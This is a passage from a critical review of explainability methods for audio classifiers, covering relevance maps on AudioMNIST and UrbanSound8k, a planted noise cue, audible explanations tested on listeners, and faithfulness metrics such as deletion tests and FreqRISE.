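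It's hard to judge how low a correlation of 0.43 is, because two waveform networks trained from different random starting weights might also disagree, and the paper gives no correlation for such a pair. The figure also doesn't measure the difference between the two original classifiers, because the second network isn't AlexNet, whose spectrograms retain timing and have coarser frequencies. The evidence suggests only that both original classifiers use low frequencies linked to pitch, though the details may differ.

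The most surprising band in the table is 18–20 Hz, which the frequency network used for women's recordings. No one speaks at that pitch, and Vielhaben and colleagues attribute it to noise. The noise might come from ventilation, traffic, or vibration reaching the microphone through a desk. If women were recorded in rooms with such noise more often than men were, the network could use the noise as a clue to gender. With only 12 women in the dataset, a few recording sessions might be enough to create the pattern. The band covers just three frequencies, though, and the network's main cue was still pitch.

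The room and date fields in AudioMNIST's metadata could help settle this. A researcher could compare the strength of the 18–20 Hz band across rooms, then filter out everything below 50 Hz and see whether accuracy falls. If the rumble varies by room but filtering doesn't lower accuracy, the cue is real but unimportant to the network's decisions.

Recording conditions have caused much worse problems in clinical speech datasets. The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people describing a picture, which researchers use to develop tests for Alzheimer's disease. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports that a classifier detected the disease with 87.6% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, found that in five other clinical speech datasets, classifiers given only silence often did as well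 as or better than those given the full recordings. This test is less applicable to AudioMNIST because the silence around each word consists of exact zeros, but there can still be noise during the word itself.

### Planting a false cue

Vielhaben and colleagues also created a noise problem on purpose to see whether DFT-LRP would reveal it. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken "zero" and to no other digit. They trained one waveform network on these recordings and another on the originals. Both reached about 94% accuracy, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem. But when the researchers added noise to other digits, the first network classified 98% of those recordings as "zero".

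The networks differed clearly in which frequencies were relevant. The normal network's relevance was on the fundamental frequency and harmonics, mostly near the beginning and end of the word. The other network's was concentrated below 50 Hz, where there was strong added noise and no speech.

The waveform maps looked mostly similar for both networks, but those for the network trained on noisy zeros also showed relevance before and after the word. That might well lead someone to suspect background noise, so the paper goes a little too far in saying that this kind of cheating can be detected only by frequency. The difference appeared because the noise covered the added silence, where samples would otherwise be zero and get no relevance. Noise that occurred only during the word would not leave this clue.

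The experiment shows that DFT-LRP can expose a strong cue that the researchers already know about. Weaker cues are harder to judge. Nobody deliberately added the 18–20 Hz noise, so there is no known answer to check the relevance map against.

### A comparison on city sounds

*XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues, 2023) used DFT-LRP to compare a waveform network with a spectrogram network on a harder task, classifying the 8,732 recordings in UrbanSound8k into ten kinds of city sound, such as sirens, drilling and barking dogs. The waveform network, 1DCNN, reached 54.94% accuracy on test recordings, and the spectrogram network, YAMNet, reached 53.52%. These accuracies are effectively equal, given standard deviations of 5 and 8 percentage points.

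The two networks tied overall but differed widely on individual classes. 1DCNN recognised 89% of the air conditioners and YAMNet only 40%, while for street music 1DCNN recognised 41% and YAMNet 84%. The most relevant frequencies also differed. For drilling, the most relevant frequency was 1,414 Hz for 1DCNN and 528 Hz for YAMNet, and for car horns it was 791 Hz and 201 Hz. YAMNet's relevance maps were almost as similar between classes as within them, with average similarities of 0.584 and 0.593 on a scale where identical maps score 1. 1DCNN's maps differed more from class to class.

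Frommholz and colleagues then altered the sounds to see whether these differences affected the networks' answers:

| Change | Effect on 1DCNN's accuracy | Effect on YAMNet's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies removed | −4.41 points | −18.19 points |
| High frequencies removed | −3.85 points | −8.48 points |
| Sirens shifted by seven semitones | −9.67 points | −25.00 points |

The city-sound researchers conclude that YAMNet relies more on pitch. This resembles the AudioMNIST result, where the network trained on frequency strengths focused more narrowly on the fundamental frequency than the waveform network did. But YAMNet also has a different architecture and about 13 times as many weights, so its spectrogram input may not be the reason. The AudioMNIST researchers used the same architecture for both networks, which makes their comparison cleaner, but they didn't test the networks with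 shifted voices.

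## Can people understand the explanations, and are the explanations faithful?

Few people can read a relevance map drawn over 8,000 samples, even if the map is accurate. Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues therefore turned the maps into sound and tested the result on 40 people. The review *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that sound is more intuitive for audio tasks and can express more than a picture that takes expertise to read.

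### Playing the relevance as sound

To make an audible explanation, the researchers multiply each sample $x_n$ by its relevance $R_n$ if the relevance is positive, and by zero otherwise:

$$a_n = x_n \max(R_n, 0)$$

For example, samples of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 with relevance 2, −1 and 0.5 become 1, 0 and 0.1. The listener hears only the parts of the signal that supported the network's answer.

They did this only for AudioNet, the waveform network. Its map has one score per sample, so the product is a waveform that can be played as sound. AlexNet's spectrograms contain the strength of each frequency but not its phase, so they don't determine a unique sound. Software can estimate the missing phase, but the listener would hear the errors in that estimate as well as the explanation.

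The method exaggerates loud moments. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* notes that under most LRP rules, a sample's relevance equals its own value times some factor $c_n$. Multiplying by the sample again gives $x_n^2 c_n$, so if two samples have the same factor and one is twice as large, it becomes four times as large in the explanation. The weights can also jump from one sample to the next, which adds frequencies that weren't in the recording and can make the result sound rough.

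Other audible explanations avoid the roughness by first separating a sound into its sources. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, audioLIME, which splits a music track into parts such as vocals and drums and then tests how each affects the classifier. The listener hears clean vocals or drums, but the explanation can only choose among the parts that the separation software produces. A spoken digit has only one source, the voice, so this approach could do little more than play back the whole word.

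### Guessing the network's answer

The 40 participants all came from the researchers' own department. They judged 20 recordings, 10 that the network had classified correctly and 10 that it had not, in four formats, including the plain recording, the audible explanation and a visual explanation. They had to guess which digit the network had chosen, even when it was not the digit spoken.

The researchers scored the guesses by informedness and markedness. For the digit 5, let $TP$ be the number of times a participant guessed "five" when the network had answered "five", and $FP$ the number of times they guessed "five" when it had answered something else. $FN$ counts the network's fives that participants missed, and $TN$ counts the cases where neither said "five". Then:

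$$\text{informedness} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP} - 1$$

$$\text{markedness} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN} - 1$$

Informedness measures how well the guesses follow the network's answers, and markedness measures how far we can trust a guess. Both are 1 for perfect guessing, about 0 for random guessing, and negative for worse-than-random guessing. Suppose the network answered "five" 20 times in 100, and participants guessed "five" in 12 of those cases and in 4 of the other 80. Informedness is 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55, and markedness is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65. Someone who always guessed "five" would get all 20 fives right but have an informedness of 0.

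For the wrongly classified recordings, audible explanations scored only 0.12 and 0.10 on the two measures, though visual explanations scored even lower. Participants would get an informedness of 0.12 if they knew the answer about one time in eight and otherwise picked one of the ten digits at random. They would then be right about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for pure guessing.

For the correctly classified recordings, participants did better with the plain recording than with the audible explanation. This is expected, since the right answer was the digit spoken and the explanation distorts the word. The wrongly classified recordings are a better test, because anyone who reports the digit they hear is always wrong, so a good score requires some information about the network. Distortion alone could bring a negative score up to about zero, by making the spoken digit harder to recognise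 so that fewer people give that wrong answer, but it could not bring the score up to 0.12. A control with randomly weighted samples would have shown how much of the improvement over the plain recording came from distortion.

The words "nine" and "five" have the same vowel but different consonants. If a network mistakes a "nine" for a "five" and the explanation keeps the vowel but weakens the "n" sounds, a listener can hear why "five" was a possible answer, but not why the network preferred it to "nine", since the vowel fits both.

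Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that audible explanations are easier to interpret than visual ones. Their results support this for the network's errors, although both formats worked badly there. Even if every participant judged all ten errors in a given format, the 400 guesses would concern only ten recordings, and another ten might give a different result. The recordings were also repeated across formats, so participants could have remembered one from an earlier trial. The study also used a reconstruction of AudioNet, so it doesn't directly test explanations of the original 2018 network.

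The choice of participants could have affected the result in either direction. People who work on explainable AI have practice in reading relevance maps, so the public might find the visual format even harder. But colleagues may have guessed which format the researchers hoped would do better.

Explanations are rarely tested on people. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026) reviews 30 studies of deep-learning models for clinical speech, from a search that ended in February 2025. None reported a formal evaluation of the explanations by clinicians, speech therapists or other stakeholders, although about half had at least one author from outside the technical fields. Only seven checked the explanations against other datasets or annotations. Ten just compared them with earlier findings, and the review warns that this encourages confirmation bias,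 since researchers may readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. The AudioMNIST gender maps carry the same risk, because people expect a gender classifier to use pitch and so a map that highlights pitch looks right to them.

### Plausible or faithful?

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model uses. A listening test can easily measure plausibility without measuring faithfulness. In *XSQ-AST* (2026), 40 listeners highlighted parts of synthetic speech, and the researchers compared these with the parts that three explanation methods marked as important to a model. The method that agreed best with the listeners put its highest-scoring moment among their top 50% in 73.3%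 of cases. But a faithful explanation should disagree with the listeners if the model relies on something none of them notice.

The AudioMNIST study is better in this respect because participants had to predict the network's answer rather than give their own. But they could predict correctly even from an unfaithful explanation. For example, an explanation that played a clear "five" whenever the network answered "five" would get a perfect score without showing why the network gave that answer.

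### LRP against other methods

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion, as in the original study. To summarise the result in one number, they plot the average probability of the correct class against the share of inputs deleted and take the area under the curve. A lower area means the network failed sooner. They can also start from silence and add the highest-ranked inputs first, and then a higher area is better.

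*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* uses both tests to compare LRP with three other methods on the digit task. Sensitivity measures how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. Gradient × input multiplies that rate of change by the input's value. Integrated gradients averages the rate of change over a series of inputs from silence to the full recording, then multiplies the average by the input's value.

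LRP scored best or tied for best in every comparison. When the researchers added samples to silence, LRP scored 0.73, compared with 0.51 for sensitivity, 0.34 for integrated gradients and 0.32 for gradient × input. The differences were smaller in the deletion test, where lower scores are better. For samples, LRP scored 0.28 and integrated gradients scored 0.35, and the two tied at 0.31 when the inputs were defined by both time and frequency. This paper also specifies its LRP rules, z-plus for the convolutional layers and epsilon for the fully connected ones, so others can repeat the comparison.

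Brüsch and colleagues found a different order with FreqRISE, their random-masking method. If $\hat{y}_c(M_n)$ is the network's output for class $c$ under mask $M_n$, the relevance of frequency $k$ is the average output over those of the $N$ masks that keep it:

$$R_k \approx \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{y}_c(M_n)\, M_n(k)$$

$M_n(k)$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps frequency $k$ and 0 if it removes it, and $p$ is the probability of keeping it, here 0.5. The masks for AudioMNIST are smooth, so they can also partly keep a frequency. A stable map takes 10,000 masks, so the network must run 10,000 times per recording, whereas LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The same method works for samples, where it is called RISE, and for inputs defined by both time and frequency.

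These are the areas for the deletion test, where lower is better:

| Task and type of input | LRP | Integrated gradients | RISE or FreqRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, time | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.207 |
| Digits, frequency | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.119 |
| Digits, time and frequency | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.076 |
| Gender, time | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Gender, frequency | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.226 |
| Gender, time and frequency | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.230 |

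On the digit task, FreqRISE clearly beats LRP when relevance is mapped over time and frequency, scoring 0.076 against 0.134 (lower is better). On gender, the methods barely differ, which may be due to the scale. Brüsch and colleagues deleted at most half of the inputs, so a network that gave the correct gender a probability of 0.5 throughout, as if guessing, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All nine gender scores are close to that. The deletions seem to remove the network's evidence early whichever method chooses them, which leaves little room for the scores to differ. With ten digits, the equivalent score is 0.05, so a good method has more room to score better than the others.

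Even the digit result isn't a clean comparison. For time and frequency, FreqRISE used smooth, heavily overlapping windows, while LRP and integrated gradients used non-overlapping rectangular windows to conserve relevance. The sharp edges of a rectangular window spread each tone over neighbouring frequencies, which may have blurred LRP's maps. Because the windows differed, FreqRISE and LRP ranked different sets of inputs, and the test deleted inputs from those different sets.

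Integrated gradients also beats LRP here on digits by time, the reverse of the earlier result. Brüsch and colleagues retrained the network, ignored negative relevance and stopped deleting at 50%, while the earlier paper stretched the horizontal axis to give the first deletions more weight. Any of these differences might have changed the ranking, so neither paper shows that LRP is generally more faithful than integrated gradients.

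The two methods' example maps differ more than you would expect from the gender scores. In one man's recording, as in the woman's recording described earlier, FreqRISE gave most weight to the fundamental frequency, but LRP gave most to the second harmonic. Both maps could reasonably describe a network that uses pitch. LRP divides the output among the frequencies present, so a harmonic that contributes gets a share. FreqRISE measures how much the output depends on a frequency when about half of the others are missing, and a harmonic may matter less if the network can find the pitch from the remaining frequencies.

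For a spoken "nine", FreqRISE's map showed relevance first near the start of the word and then in two separate patterns. LRP's time-frequency map marked most of the sound as relevant, with louder parts seemingly given more relevance. Brüsch and colleagues consider this unhelpful.

### Why zero is not neutral

Artefacts like the clicks in the original deletion test can also affect all these scores. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* warns that a network may fail simply because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured how networks respond to what replaces the deleted sound.

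Researchers tested three ways of replacing the sound in a clip, and none was neutral. They used 1,100 clips and three classifiers that score 527 kinds of sound. When they replaced a whole clip with zeros, two of the classifiers gave their highest score to "Silence" and the third to "Music". When they replaced each frequency with its average strength, one classifier gave "Mains hum" an average confidence of 0.69. Random noise produced answers such as "White noise" and "Static".

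They then masked parts of each clip. If masking only removed evidence, they reasoned, the scores should move along a straight line between those for the fully masked clip and those for the original. Let $d$ be the change in scores from the fully masked clip to the original, and $\Delta v$ the change from the fully masked clip to a partly masked one. The progress along the line, $\tau$, and the distance from it, $d_\perp$, are:

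$$\tau = \frac{\Delta v \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \lVert \Delta v - \tau d \rVert$$

Suppose there are only two scores, with $d$ = (4, 0) and $\Delta v$ = (2, 1.5). The partly masked clip is then halfway along the line but 1.5 away from it. Its total movement is 2.5, so its distance from the line is 60% of that movement. In the experiment, this figure was between 41% and 77%, depending on the classifier and the replacement.

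Some of this may not be an artefact. If a clip contains a dog and a passing car, removing the bark should lower the dog score more than the car score, and that also moves the result off the line. But the directions depended on the replacement as well as the classifier, which suggests that the replacement had an effect.

The AudioMNIST networks have no "silence" class, so they output a digit or a gender even when the input is all zeros. If a network tends to classify silence as "six", its score for "six" will fall slowly under deletion, however good the explanation is.

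A test can also favour methods that resemble it. FreqRISE finds important frequencies by setting frequencies to zero, and the deletion test does the same. Buck and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results. They divided the spectrum of machine sounds into five bands, removed one at a time, and correlated the change in a fault detector's output with the relevance each method had given that band. Occlusion, which also works by removing parts of the input, scored 0.884. Grad-CAM, which uses a network's convolutional layers, scored 0.536, integrated gradients 0.530, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, 0.400. They didn't test LRP. Their bands are 1,600 Hz wide, so on AudioMNIST a single band would hold the fundamental frequency, many harmonics and the first formant, and the test couldn't show whether a network uses pitch or formants.

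### Tests with a known answer

A better test is to compare explanations with an answer researchers already know. Both the LRP and FreqRISE papers do this with artificial signals made of sine waves, where a network has to detect which of four frequencies are present. In Brüsch and colleagues' test, when the network was trained on signals with little noise, LRP's top-ranked frequencies were correct 99.1% of the time and FreqRISE's 100%. When it was trained on noisy signals, LRP fell to 63.8% and integrated gradients to 52.4%, while FreqRISE stayed at 100%. This is stronger evidence for FreqRISE than the deletion scores, although a small network detecting sine waves is a much simpler case than AudioNet recognising speech.

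Bolaños and colleagues did something similar with more realistic sounds, using tasks where they knew when the important event happened, such as detecting the word "little" in a sentence or counting the kick drums in a sequence of ten drum hits. They masked short segments of each recording, fitted simpler models to the resulting changes in output, and checked whether the segments these models ranked as important coincided with the event. For "little", every method was almost perfect. For the drums, a method called SHAP matched the event times worst but got the best result on a standard faithfulness score.

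The event times are only an approximate reference, because a network may not need the whole event. A kick drum, for example, is loudest at the start and then fades. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's score rose to nearly perfect, but the order of the methods stayed the same. SHAP's low rank therefore doesn't seem to come from the imprecise reference.

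This approach doesn't transfer directly to AudioMNIST, since each recording contains one word and we already know where it is. Researchers could join recordings of several digits and train a network to detect one of them. That would test whether LRP highlights the right word, but not whether it highlights the right frequencies within that word.

Several other papers also advise against relying on a single measure. Frehr and colleagues, who tested a new masking method on AudioMNIST, found that faithfulness scores don't always track the model's accuracy, and recommend reading them alongside other measures and the maps themselves. According to *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), agreement between methods isn't enough either; the paper suggests that only methods designed for speech may be reliable enough. Other research from 2026 found that explanations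 of audio classifiers can change considerably even when the classifier's answer does not.

### What the hidden units encode

Even a faithful relevance map shows only which parts of the input a classifier relies on. It might show that AudioNet relies on 120 and 240 Hz, but not whether one of its units detects pitch or several units respond to separate harmonics. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* tries to answer this kind of question by describing what individual units respond to.

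The method takes 57 acoustic measurements of each clip and turns high and low values into tags such as "bright", "soft" and "melodic". For each of the 32 units in a music classifier's last hidden layer, a program looks for a combination of tags that fits the clips that strongly activate the unit but not those that barely activate it. A description such as "soft and melodic" counts as confirmed if at least half of the new clips that match it strongly activate the unit. Descriptions of several units passed this test, and further statistical tests supported most of them.

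However, the classifier's inputs were the same 57 measurements, so the tags are rough versions of what the network received, and some match between tags and units is expected. AudioNet receives only raw samples, so finding a unit in it that responds to high pitch would be more informative. Researchers would then need to switch that unit off and see whether the network's answers change, because a unit can respond to pitch without much affecting the output.
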